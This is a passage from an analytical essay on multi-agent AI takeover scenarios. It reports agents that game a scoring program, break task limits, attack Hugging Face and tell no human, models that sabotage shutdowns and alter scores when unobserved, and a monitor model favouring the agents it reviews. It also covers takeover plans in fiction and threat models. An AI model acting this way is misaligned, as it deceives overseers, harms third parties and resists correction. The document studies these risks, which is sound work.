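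The reply also implies that if a company's copies form a faction because the company gave them the same instructions, the faction serves the company's purpose. The danger would then come mainly from whoever writes the instructions, as in the story of the chief executive who takes over the world. For the AI itself to take over, the copies would have to share a goal that nobody wrote into the prompt.

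An experiment could help distinguish between the two views. Researchers would give many copies separate jobs, let them find one another, and observe whether they stuck to their jobs.

### About 1,200 agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally came close to testing whether copies of one model act as one agent. It started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave each other messages, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

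Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many of those on the message board had tasks that were impossible as set, because the flaw they had to use gave them no way in. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the targets. The agents set out together to trick the program that marked their answers, and aimed to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked.

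METR used an AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had several reasons, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
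| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

These aims are very different from Agent-4's plan to control its successor. Only about a fifth of the agents mentioned the group as a reason for joining. Their behavior looked much more collective, though. Agents shared their discoveries even when this didn't help with their own tasks. METR noticed no free-riding and found very few cases of explicit trading.

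The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 agents the researchers picked at random had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Projects could therefore continue after the copies that began them had stopped, much as *AI 2027* supposes in the footnote.

Some agents also took risks that would probably ruin their own chances so that the others would learn something. One got permission for such an experiment on the condition that it "accept permadeath", and went ahead. This seems to be only weak evidence for the footnote's claim that single copies don't mind shutdown, because the volunteers were giving up very little. The agents who recruited them looked for ones with little budget left, and several volunteers believed that the scoring program would fail them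 anyway.

Agents with more to lose were less willing. One promised to take part in an experiment, tried to delay for two hours, and seems to have agreed only after another agent pressured it. Another thought of a way for agents to send back information about the scoring program after their runs had ended, but deleted its own version minutes before finishing because it might have spoiled its score.

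The agents also got in each other's way. They set up rules for putting work on hold and vetoing other agents' plans, but some agents ignored the rules. When one agent found that someone had changed a shared file, it wondered whether the change was reckless or malicious. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender, which copies in a hive mind would not need to do. In four days the agents had built something more like a hastily assembled company, with managers, disputes and a good deal of wasted effort.

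### The agents that didn't join

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but did not attack were therefore probably not running at the time. Many of the agents that joined knew that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this and carried on, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

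A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another used its stolen access but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

METR searched all its records and found that no agent told a human and only three to six considered it. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't their job, or couldn't see how to do it and didn't look for a way. Others reported the problem to the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority. This result should worry a developer most, because the agents in METR's records had hundreds of chances for one honest copy to raise the alarm.

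The investigation covers only agents that used the board, which were usually stuck on an impossible task. Tens of thousands of others took the same test and never appeared there. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how an average copy would behave. The investigation does suggest that a group can do serious damage without most of the copies, since 1,200 were enough.

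This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about goals. The agents had different targets, but their instructions were nearly identical and they faced the same scoring program, so in practice they had the same job. That fits the view that goals come from instructions. But the instructions also told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that restriction. They took their aim from the instructions but not their limits, and whatever limits their training had given them rarely stopped them. We would learn more from a test in which some copies had orders to catch the others, which no agent on the board had.

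The incident shows little about what rival developers' models would do. About 95% of the agents were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and most or all of the rest were OpenAI's already released GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents therefore didn't need identical weights to cooperate, but the same company had trained both models. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases. That training might explain much of their behaviour, but the investigation didn't cover that question. In separate incidents, other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. A board shared by agents from two competing companies would be much better evidence about Agent-4 and Deep-2.

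### Would one copy report another?

The investigators themselves ran into the problem of AIs judging AIs. They had six days to read over a thousand very long records, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that Sol often took the side of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was an attack. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary had made the behaviour sound worse than it was, since the other agents had approved the behaviour.

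METR did not catch Sol lying, though it can't rule that out. *AI 2027* raises the concern that an AI used to monitor another will conspire with it. A monitor that sympathizes with the AI it watches could also let an attack through without conspiring, and a developer would have trouble telling sympathy from conspiracy.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect another AI from shutdown. The eight models came from American and Chinese developers and included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers gave each model an ordinary task and let it learn about its past dealings with the other AI, but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight models sometimes did so anyway, by putting deliberate errors into their answers, switching off the shutdown process or trying to copy the other AI's weights to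 another computer.

The models did this more often for AIs that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, but they also did it for AIs they recognised as uncooperative. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another AI was present. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded another AI accurately when they thought humans were watching, and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but on behalf of another AI.

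*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* weakens the reading that those results show a loyalty among AIs, which would make copies useless as guards. It repeated the main tests on five of the eight models and found the same protective behaviour, including the stronger effect for cooperative partners. But when it replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, it found no significant difference, so the models seem to have been protecting a colleague, whether AI or human. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the behaviour also became less common overall as the models got larger, though not steadily.

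This is only slightly reassuring to a developer that wants one copy to guard another, since a copy that covers for the others is a bad guard whatever its motive. It matters more for the takeover scenarios, because Agent-4's copies side with each other against humans, and a model that protects people and AIs about equally has no obvious reason to do the same.

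## Would the AIs of rival developers make a deal with each other?

Both endings of *AI 2027* finish with a deal between the AIs of rival developers, and so does the 2026 variant that Steven Veld wrote for AI Futures Project. These deals are more surprising than cooperation between copies of one model, which start out alike, because the rival AIs have different goals and advise governments that are arming against each other. In scenarios with a lone AI, it makes no deals because nobody else is strong enough to be worth bargaining with.

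### Partners who would betray each other

In Veld's variant, the first partnership is a secret one between the stolen Agent-4 and DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1. It is somewhat like a corporate merger, in that hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work side by side throughout DeepCent's research, and each AI comes to depend on the other.

Agent-4 and Deep-1, which becomes Deep-2, cooperate without trusting each other. In his commentary for AI Futures Project, Veld writes that the best policy for each is to cooperate while that is useful, "then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". Neither ever reaches that point, because either one alone would lose to the United States. Agent-4 brings better algorithms and, later, a following in a dozen countries, and Deep-1 brings China's chips and the confidence of its government.

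This kind of cooperation needs no enforcement, but it lasts only as long as the need for it. When DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 at the end of October, Deep-2 is nearly as capable as Agent-4 and could drop it. Deep-2 has a reason not to, since the Americans still have far more compute than both of them. If the American programme collapsed that month, Deep-2 would have much less use for an ally.

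By December the two AIs want a settlement with Elara-3, the mostly aligned American AI, but mutual need can't hold this deal together. Elara-3 will probably become superintelligent and could then easily defeat them, though there is a smaller chance that they get decisive weapons first. The winner will have no need to keep its word, so a promise to share space decades from now is worthless unless something forces the winner to honour it.

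### How Consensus-1 enforces the bargain

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American Safer-4 and the Chinese DeepCent-2 enforce their treaty by designing Consensus-1, a new AI whose first priority is to uphold it, ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with the new ones. The scenario argues that anyone who can train a superintelligence to follow a company's written rules can also train one to follow a treaty. Veld compares the result to people who fear that their neighbours will rob them and so accept a government, a stronger power that punishes theft.

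Replacing the chips takes several months. Factories switch to tamper-evident chips, and each country upgrades its data centres in stages so that both finish at about the same time. If one country cheats when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. Inspectors don't have to find every chip, because the converted machines must find hidden data centres, including their own country's.

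This works only once enough chips have been converted. If only compute matters in such a fight, each country starts with 100 units, and converted chips count for the other side, a country that cheats after converting 30% of its chips has 70 units against 130, which is hopeless. After converting only 5%, it has 95 against 105 and might well risk it. In the slowdown ending, the United States had five times DeepCent's compute a few months before the deal. With 500 units against 100, it could cheat after converting 30% and still have 350 against 250. It would lose its advantage only once it had converted 40%.

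A weaker country should therefore insist that the stronger one convert faster, but in the scenario both convert on the same schedule. The scenario does suggest replacing the most important chips first, which would make a country lose more by cheating early.

In Veld's variant the signatories switch off most of the world's AI compute until the new chips are ready, and their intelligence agencies hope to have kept undeclared chips below 5% of the total. Hidden clusters that small couldn't do much research at first, but an appendix to *AI 2027* warns that over a longer period the advantage goes to whichever country is better at smuggling and spying. The Americans also need a huge surveillance effort to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its stock of viruses. Veld notes that the checks on data centres work only because people had already invested in the technology.

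### Who hears the truth

All three bargains use the same machinery and include a public treaty. They differ in whether anyone tells a human about the rest.

| Deal | AIs involved | Humans who know the real terms | Split of space | Outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI, both misaligned | None | Not given | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone |
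| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4, aligned, and DeepCent-2, misaligned | The White House | Most to Safer-4 and the Americans, the rest to DeepCent-2 | They survive under a world government that America controls |
| Veld's variant | Elara-3, mostly aligned, with Agent-4 and Deep-2, both misaligned | The White House | 25% to Elara-3 for America and its allies, 25% to Agent-4, 50% to Deep-2 | They keep Earth and survive under an American-led world government |

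In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland use C. S. Lewis's word "conditioners" for those who shape all later generations as they please. The conditioners in the race ending are Agent-4's copies and their Chinese counterparts, while in the slowdown ending they are the human members of the Oversight Committee, because Safer-4 works for the committee.

DeepCent-2 makes its offer to Safer-4 in a way it can deny. For example, it might use euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand but Beijing would never accept as proof. DeepCent-2 cares only about gathering power, compute and the kinds of information that helped it in training, so it will let the Americans replace the Chinese government with a puppet state in return for a few percent more of outer space.

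The White House learns all this from Safer-4 and could warn China. In the scenario, American officials might try to prove their honesty with a lie detector, but China wouldn't trust an American machine, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. By then the Americans also have less reason to try, since the deal gives them most of space and eventually China.

An aligned AI's honesty protects the people it answers to. In Veld's variant, only the highest levels of the US government learn about the division of space. The allies can now vote on decisions that might give America a decisive strategic advantage, but the White House decides on this deal without them.

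### Why the weaker side gets three-quarters

The misaligned AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at 10%, yet they get 75% of space. The usual theory of war would predict a share of about 10%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* begins with the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. War destroys a great deal, so both sides should prefer a settlement that divides the stakes roughly according to their military strength.

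Veld admits that Agent-4 and Deep-2 ask for more than is "fair". He explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is as cautious as the humans it represents, so it would rather take a small share of the universe than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have less to lose, because the Americans will soon overtake them and make them irrelevant. They also value whole galaxies so highly that they will risk destruction for a small chance of winning.

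A simple bargaining model can illustrate how far these reasons go. Veld gives no formula, so the numbers below are only an illustration. In the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Let x be the misaligned AIs' share of space. Without a deal they have a 10% chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.1 to them. Let u(1 − x) be the value the human side places on its own share, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of space, and let d be the value it expects from a war. The agreed share x then maximises

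(x − 0.1)(u(1 − x) − d)

If the human side values space in proportion to its size, the AIs' share is x = (1.1 − d)/2, where d is the expected value of war to humans as a fraction of the value of all of space. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning everything in a war, so if the war did no damage, d would be 0.9 and the AIs would get 10%. If war left humans with nothing even when they won, d would be 0 and the AIs would get 55%.

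A cautious side values its first share of space more than later ones. If the value of a share is its square root, a quarter of space is worth half as much as all of it. The AIs then get 70% of space in a deal if war would leave the human side with nothing. For them to get 75%, a quarter of space would have to be worth nearly 60% as much as the whole.

| How the human side values its share | What it expects from war | Misaligned AIs' share |
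|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | A 90% chance of everything, at no cost | 10% |
| Square root of size | A 90% chance of everything, at no cost | 15% |
| In proportion to size | Nothing | 55% |
| Square root of size | Nothing | 70% |
| Size to the power 0.38 | Nothing | 75% |

When war would do little damage, caution raises the AIs' share by only about five percentage points. Most of the increase comes from the fear of ruin. In the proportional case with a ruinous war, cutting the AIs' chance of takeover from 10% to zero lowers their share only from 55% to 50%. An AI with no hope of winning could still claim half of space if it could wreck everything for the winner. Such an AI may gain more in a negotiation from a stock of viruses than from a real plan to take over.

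Veld's split requires the human side to be very afraid of war, and it isn't obvious that it should be. The United States would probably win, and survivors of a terrible war could still settle other planets. If the human side would lose half of what it expected to win by going to war, d would be 0.45 and the AIs would get about a third in the proportional case. On the other hand, the people Elara-3 represents are alive now, and most of them would presumably give up a distant galaxy to avoid a plague, since even a quarter of space is more than they could ever use.

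The model also treats Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one bargainer. If they bargain separately and war is ruinous, the three parties split the gain from peace equally, and the two AIs together get 70% even when the human side isn't especially cautious. The formula ignores time, too. Elara-3 grows stronger every week, so humans would normally benefit from stalling. Agent-4 and Deep-2 therefore have to threaten to attack soon, and their threat is believable because attacking gives them a 10% chance while waiting gives them almost none.

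### Why such a bargain might fail

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. Agent-4 has hidden backdoors in many countries' military software, but it can't prove this without showing where they are, which would let the Americans close them. Elara-3 therefore has to guess whether the threat is real. If it overestimates the threat, it gives away too much of space, and if it underestimates the threat, it may reject the offer and end up at war.

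AIs might be able to reveal more to each other than governments can, by opening their logs and memories to inspection. But the variant gives little reason to expect this to help, because Agent-4 had doctored its logs before Elara-3 examined them.

The other reason is that a side may be unable to convince its rival that it will keep the bargain once it becomes stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both problems, especially this one, create a serious risk that a state will attack before a rival builds superintelligence. Consensus-1 would solve the problem of broken promises, but only if the two sides can avoid fighting while they build it.

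Control of the world can also seem impossible to divide. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are another case of the promise problem, not a separate cause of war. Two sides can draw lots for something they can't share, as long as the loser will accept the result.

Gatlen, a blogger who wrote a long response to *AI 2027* in 2025, proposes a lottery of this sort for Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI. In his example, a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that DeepCent's AI does, which would double each AI's chances. The Nash solution would divide the gain from avoiding a fight equally, giving Agent-5 a 65% chance and DeepCent's AI a 35% chance. Gatlen acknowledges that someone has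 to carry out the deletion, and no stronger third party exists to do it, so his lottery has the same enforcement problem as the division of space.

The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add that the expense of keeping peace may also cause war. Some people want to leave Veld's interim treaty, for example, because they fear the shutdown will completely ruin the economy. The AIs of all the rival countries advise their governments to stay in, and the treaty survives. The arrangement is fragile, because it could have ended if even one AI had advised its government to leave, though each AI had a strong interest in keeping it.

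### Would an AI trust its own successor?

Gatlen mainly doubts whether AIs could build a reliable Consensus-1 at all. He starts with Agent-4, which has about a month to design a successor loyal to it and might be as worried as OpenBrain's safety team was. He puts the chance that Agent-4 would align a successor well enough in that time at 7.4%, and the chance that it would think it had succeeded at 21.3%. He labels both figures as intuition.

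He argues that an Agent-4 with doubts would have good reason to stall. It might write code only a little better than Agent-3's, which would still be better than any other AI's. Or it might let a flaw into Agent-5, report the flaw itself and propose a promising line of research to fix it. He thinks that if Agent-4 did have doubts, there is a 58.2% chance that stalling would delay Agent-5 by three months or more. Together, his figures imply an overall chance of about 46% of such a delay. A three-month delay would erase OpenBrain's two-month lead, unless DeepCent's AI was stalling for the same reason.

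*AI 2027* had already answered part of this objection in its notes. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, aligning a successor is easier for Agent-4 than for humans. Besides having more skill, speed and numbers, Agent-4 can try designs that contain copies of itself. Agent-5's single goal also keeps the task simple. But the notes also list the difficulty of aligning a successor as a reason why an AI might try to escape instead of building one. Kokotajlo and Lifland evidently weren't sure either, and their story would change a lot if Agent-4 weren't confident that it could align Agent-5.

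Gatlen expects Agent-4 to build Agent-5 eventually, whether or not Agent-5 is aligned, if DeepCent is about to produce something better. Competition can force even a worried AI into the same gamble as OpenBrain's executives.

The same fear applies to Consensus-1, because its designers give it power over themselves. How much this should deter them depends on how well they would do without a deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect 75% of space if Consensus-1 keeps the bargain, and a 10% chance of everything if they fight. If they value space in proportion to its size, the bargain is better for them when Consensus-1 has more than about a 13% chance of working. In Gatlen's example, where each AI doubles its chances by making a deal, that chance would have to be more than half. An AI that was almost sure to win without a deal would need to be almost sure that Consensus-1 would work, so fear of successors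 should deter a strong AI much more than a desperate one. Veld's AIs are only "fairly certain" that they built the deal into Consensus-1, but that is well above the 13% that Agent-4 and Deep-2 need.

### Bargaining with a much smarter AI

Gatlen finds the cooperation in the race ending especially hard to believe because the two AIs are so unequal. In early 2028 DeepCent's AI is only slightly superhuman, and by the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. DeepCent's AI can't easily tell whether Agent-5 has hidden something in their joint design. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car offer low prices for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling. DeepCent's AI would have to demand a very large share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give up.

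He accepts that a weak AI can have something to bargain with. DeepCent's AI could get China to threaten or bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. He puts the chance that it has enough influence to make a deal worthwhile at 69.9%, if negotiating and enforcing the deal took no resources.

If the stronger AI wants an agreement, it has a reason to choose a design for the enforcer that the weaker one can check. The plan for training safe models in *AI 2027* similarly relies on weaker AIs checking stronger ones. Humans can't read Safer-3's thoughts, but the less capable Safer-2 can, and each later model then oversees a smarter one. Checking is harder when the smarter AI may be trying to cheat, as Elara-3 found with Agent-4. The weaker AI may also have to accept a simpler and slower enforcer than the stronger one could build.

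Gatlen also objects that an AI's goals are spread through its whole network, so nobody may be able to extract them and combine them with another AI's. He thinks it 90.1% likely that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its values with over 99% accuracy. This is a serious problem for the race ending, where Consensus-1 inherits the values of both its parents. It matters much less for the other two bargains, where Consensus-1 enforces the terms of a treaty. To give Deep-2 half of space, Consensus-1 has to know where the boundary is and what counts as crossing it, and Deep-2 can decide what to do on its own side.

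Veld first wrote an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that protected many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. He was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and couldn't tell whether the similarity came from something about the world or from his own lack of imagination. He had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and two of that scenario's writers helped choose his events, so the similarity is weak evidence that real AIs would find the same solution.

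### A common interest, kept secret

Two misaligned AIs can make these bargains without liking each other. DeepCent-2 sides with Agent-5 because people are an obstacle to both.

A weaker AI could instead give humans proof of what Agent-5 is doing, which would be very valuable to them because Agent-5 threatens them. But it would need something in return, and humans have no equivalent of Consensus-1 to enforce their promises. Once the danger had passed, they could switch the weaker AI off. If governments could make credible promises to an AI, the common interest between misaligned AIs would be much weaker. In Veld's variant, Agent-4 considers a deal with humans and eventually makes one through Elara-3, but only after it has acquired enough weapons to be dangerous.

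The AIs must also hide the real terms from most of the people who sign the treaty. According to Veld, leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think it covers much less than it does, the AIs can easily trick them, and the main alternative is war. The prospect of war would persuade even a suspicious government. The hidden terms would be hard to notice, since they don't take effect until people begin to settle space.

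Secrecy looks harder for the humans to maintain. In Veld's variant, American officials know that Deep-2 has deceived the Chinese government, and they have to keep quiet for the better part of a year while factories make the new chips. A single whistleblower got the memo about Agent-4 into the *New York Times*. If someone leaked the division of space during that year, China could withdraw from the treaty while most of the old chips were still in place. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a leak would come too late for Beijing to undo the agreement.

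## Could other AIs and ordinary defences stop a rogue AI?

In two stories from 2025, one AI takes over a world that has several AI developers. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, the fictional company OpenEye builds a model named U3, which evades its monitoring, helps to start a war between the United States and China, and releases biological weapons. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI named Sable that escapes from its developer and spreads a disease that causes cancer. People then give AI more and more compute in the hope of finding cures, which makes Sable stronger.

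No rival's AI prevents the takeover in either story. Real rivals could fail too, because a rival's model is useful only if it is nearly as capable as the rogue, is on people's side, and has owners who know there is a rogue to stop. A rogue that stays hidden long enough never faces an opponent. But a writer whose scenario includes several developers has to explain why none of them stops the takeover, which Bostrom could avoid by assuming that his AI had no peers.

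### Copying the rogue

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) set out what would have to be true for people to keep their share of the future when some AIs are misaligned. He supposes that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. By influence he means resources that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, chips and knowledge.

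The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy ("steal") the winning strategy.

Under the assumption, people would keep their share of the world's resources. Suppose that people and the AIs serving them hold 90 units of resources and a rogue AI holds 10. If the rogue finds a way to double its holdings every year and the other AIs do the same, then after three years people and their AIs have 720 units and the rogue has 80, still a tenth of the total.

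If the others copy the rogue's strategy late, they lose some ground but keep most of the total. For example, if the rogue doubles its holdings from 10 to 20 in the year before anyone copies it, while everyone else's stay at 90, its share rises to about 18% and then stays there. A permanent handicap is much worse. If the rogue instead doubles every year from the same start and everyone else grows by only 50%, it overtakes them within eight years.

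The arithmetic also depends on growth being exponential, because a leader pulls away if growth is faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, told 80,000 Hours that in the worst case, one discovery, such as a way to multiply compute by a hundred, would let its finder make all the other discoveries first.

Faster growth would help people in the example if their 90 units worked as one. If nine competing companies held ten units each, each company would only match the rogue, and a small lead would let the rogue outgrow them all. Pooling their resources would fix this, but it would also leave fewer independent AIs that could detect a rogue.

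Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that an AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, while a rogue AI plans with all its ability and exploits those mistakes. People may not even understand a subtle strategy well enough to let their own AI copy it.

Christiano answered that he meant an AI with a broad instruction, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples of safe AIs were much narrower, like an assistant that arranges a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai thought Christiano relied on narrow instructions to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow examples described steps in training, and that the finished AI would know everything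 misaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

Even if Christiano is right about the training, users of such an AI have to trust plans they can't follow. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee trusts Agent-5 in this way, and Agent-5 is misaligned. The assumption therefore helps people only after somebody has solved alignment and can tell that they have.

Christiano also worried that people who have a choice might use it badly. Some might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Others might care less about the distant future than the AI does. He thought this second problem would give misaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that such an advantage could still deprive humanity of much of what the universe has to offer.

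Another weakness of the example is that its AIs only accumulate resources, while a rogue can also destroy them. Suppose that each unit spent on an attack destroys ten of the enemy's units. The rogue spends 5 of its 10 units and destroys 50 of the other AIs' 90. The other AIs copy the method and eliminate the rogue's last 5 units at a cost of half a unit. People win, but have lost more than half of what they had. If the lost units are cities, people would have needed a way to block the attack, because copying it afterwards did not protect them.

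### Honesty, permission and the freedom to do harm

Aligned and misaligned AIs differ in how freely they can use a strategy. In his commentary for AI Futures Project, Steven Veld lists two advantages for each.

He thinks the truth favours an aligned AI and wins in the long run, because false stories contain inconsistencies. But the week of tests in his scenario is too short for human scientists to find them. Agent-4 also has ready excuses. When word gets out that it has helped criminals, it claims that they tricked it into ignoring its own rules. Users really do this to AI models, so the excuse is hard to disprove.

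Inspectors can use the truth more easily when they have a technical test. American auditors in the scenario look for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a pattern that identifies the model running on a server, using a method that Elara-3 helped develop. Veld is very unsure whether the method would work against an AI trying to evade it. If it didn't, inspectors would have to check everything a data centre was running.

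The aligned AI's other advantage is that people will support it once they know which AI is aligned. This support decides the outcome in Veld's scenario, because American compute lets Elara-3 overtake Agent-4. If Agent-4 had first won over Washington instead of Brazil or Pakistan, it would have received the compute.

Veld counts the freedom to cause harm among the misaligned AI's advantages. Developers train aligned AIs to be harmless, while a misaligned one may find harm useful. Causing damage may be easier than preventing it in some fields, such as biology or hacking, and a rogue AI can attack wherever defence is weakest. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have done this and eventually taken over if Elara-3 had been slower to surpass them. People survive in his scenario because their AI grows faster, and he doesn't claim that anyone had built defences that would have stopped the rogue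 AIs.

The misaligned AI can also act without permission. Agent-4 helps criminals so that the police will depend on it. Elara-3 wouldn't consider doing this, or would first have to ask its company or the government. Its restrictions are a particular disadvantage online, where Agent-4 and Deep-2 spread stories regardless of the law, honesty or public approval.

People could reduce the handicap by giving Elara-3 more freedom, for example by agreeing in advance on what it may do when a rogue attacks a power grid. But a government that misjudges an AI and gives it this authority has armed a rogue. Frightened officials might also make the opposite mistake and switch off every AI they can reach, including those that could have fought the rogue, while copies of it survive on computers nobody has found. The shutdown in Veld's scenario is less dangerous because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have already agreed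 to the treaty.

### Filters, secure code and loyal assistants

Most critics of *AI 2027* doubt that AI will improve so quickly, but Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the fast timeline for the sake of argument and disputes the ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a civilisation with that kind of medicine should be much harder to kill with a virus.

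Buterin lists defences that engineers are already developing against biological weapons like those that Consensus-1 quietly spreads and then triggers in the race ending. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light clean the air. Cheap automatic tests identify infections within hours. Sequencing can find unfamiliar viruses in the environment, whereas ordinary PCR tests detect only known genetic sequences. He also expects better ways of strengthening the immune system. Constant sequencing should reveal several viruses that become dangerous only in combination, so an attack that relies on a chemical trigger wouldn't stay secret.

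He estimates that better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, fast testing by 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, not even measles, could keep spreading.

That is true only near the top of his range. Without immunity or precautions, someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 other people. An 18-fold cut reduces this to between 0.7 and 1, so outbreaks die out. A 10-fold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles still spreads. The measures also have to be nearly everywhere. If each case would normally infect 15 people, and the 18-fold protection covers only half of the places where those infections happen, each case still infects about eight.

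If the protection works well enough that each case infects 0.8 others on average, a hundred initial infections lead to about five hundred in all before the outbreak ends. To reach everyone, the AI would then have to infect a fifth of humanity directly, rather than release a dozen viruses in major cities and wait for them to spread.

Buterin doesn't think people would come through such a war unharmed. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural defences might not recognise. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*. A good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

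This deterrent seems weaker than he suggests. Consensus-1 could wait until it had a way around better filters, and the misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* are very patient. Agent-4 and Deep-2 in Veld's scenario have reason to ignore the deterrent because waiting is too risky for them.

Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run the world's physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments develop their own open technology or all rely on one contractor such as Palantir.

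He expects defenders to eventually win against hackers. If only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker will find many bugs at first. Once software developers have equally good tools, they can find the bugs before releasing the code, or use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Some flaws will remain because people's intentions are hard to specify, and companies will keep writing careless code where security doesn't matter. He doesn't think either problem applies to stopping an attacker from taking over the machine that keeps people alive.

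Part of his evidence is that bugs per thousand lines of code have fallen among the best-secured programs. He took this trend from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, so it deserves some caution. Length matters too, since a program with half the bugs per line but three times the lines has more bugs overall. His argument is stronger for small, critical systems, which engineers could keep short and check completely. He also wants chip makers to design factories so that others can verify the hardware, because secure software won't help on a compromised chip.

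He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code, then superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. But in the scenario's race ending, the misaligned AIs have that capacity, and they could write perfectly secure code for themselves while leaving holes in everyone else's.

Buterin recommends countering persuasion with a more fragmented internet and personal AIs that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a slightly less superhuman analyst. He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for scams and rumours on the user's phone. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have them.

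### Who would build the defences?

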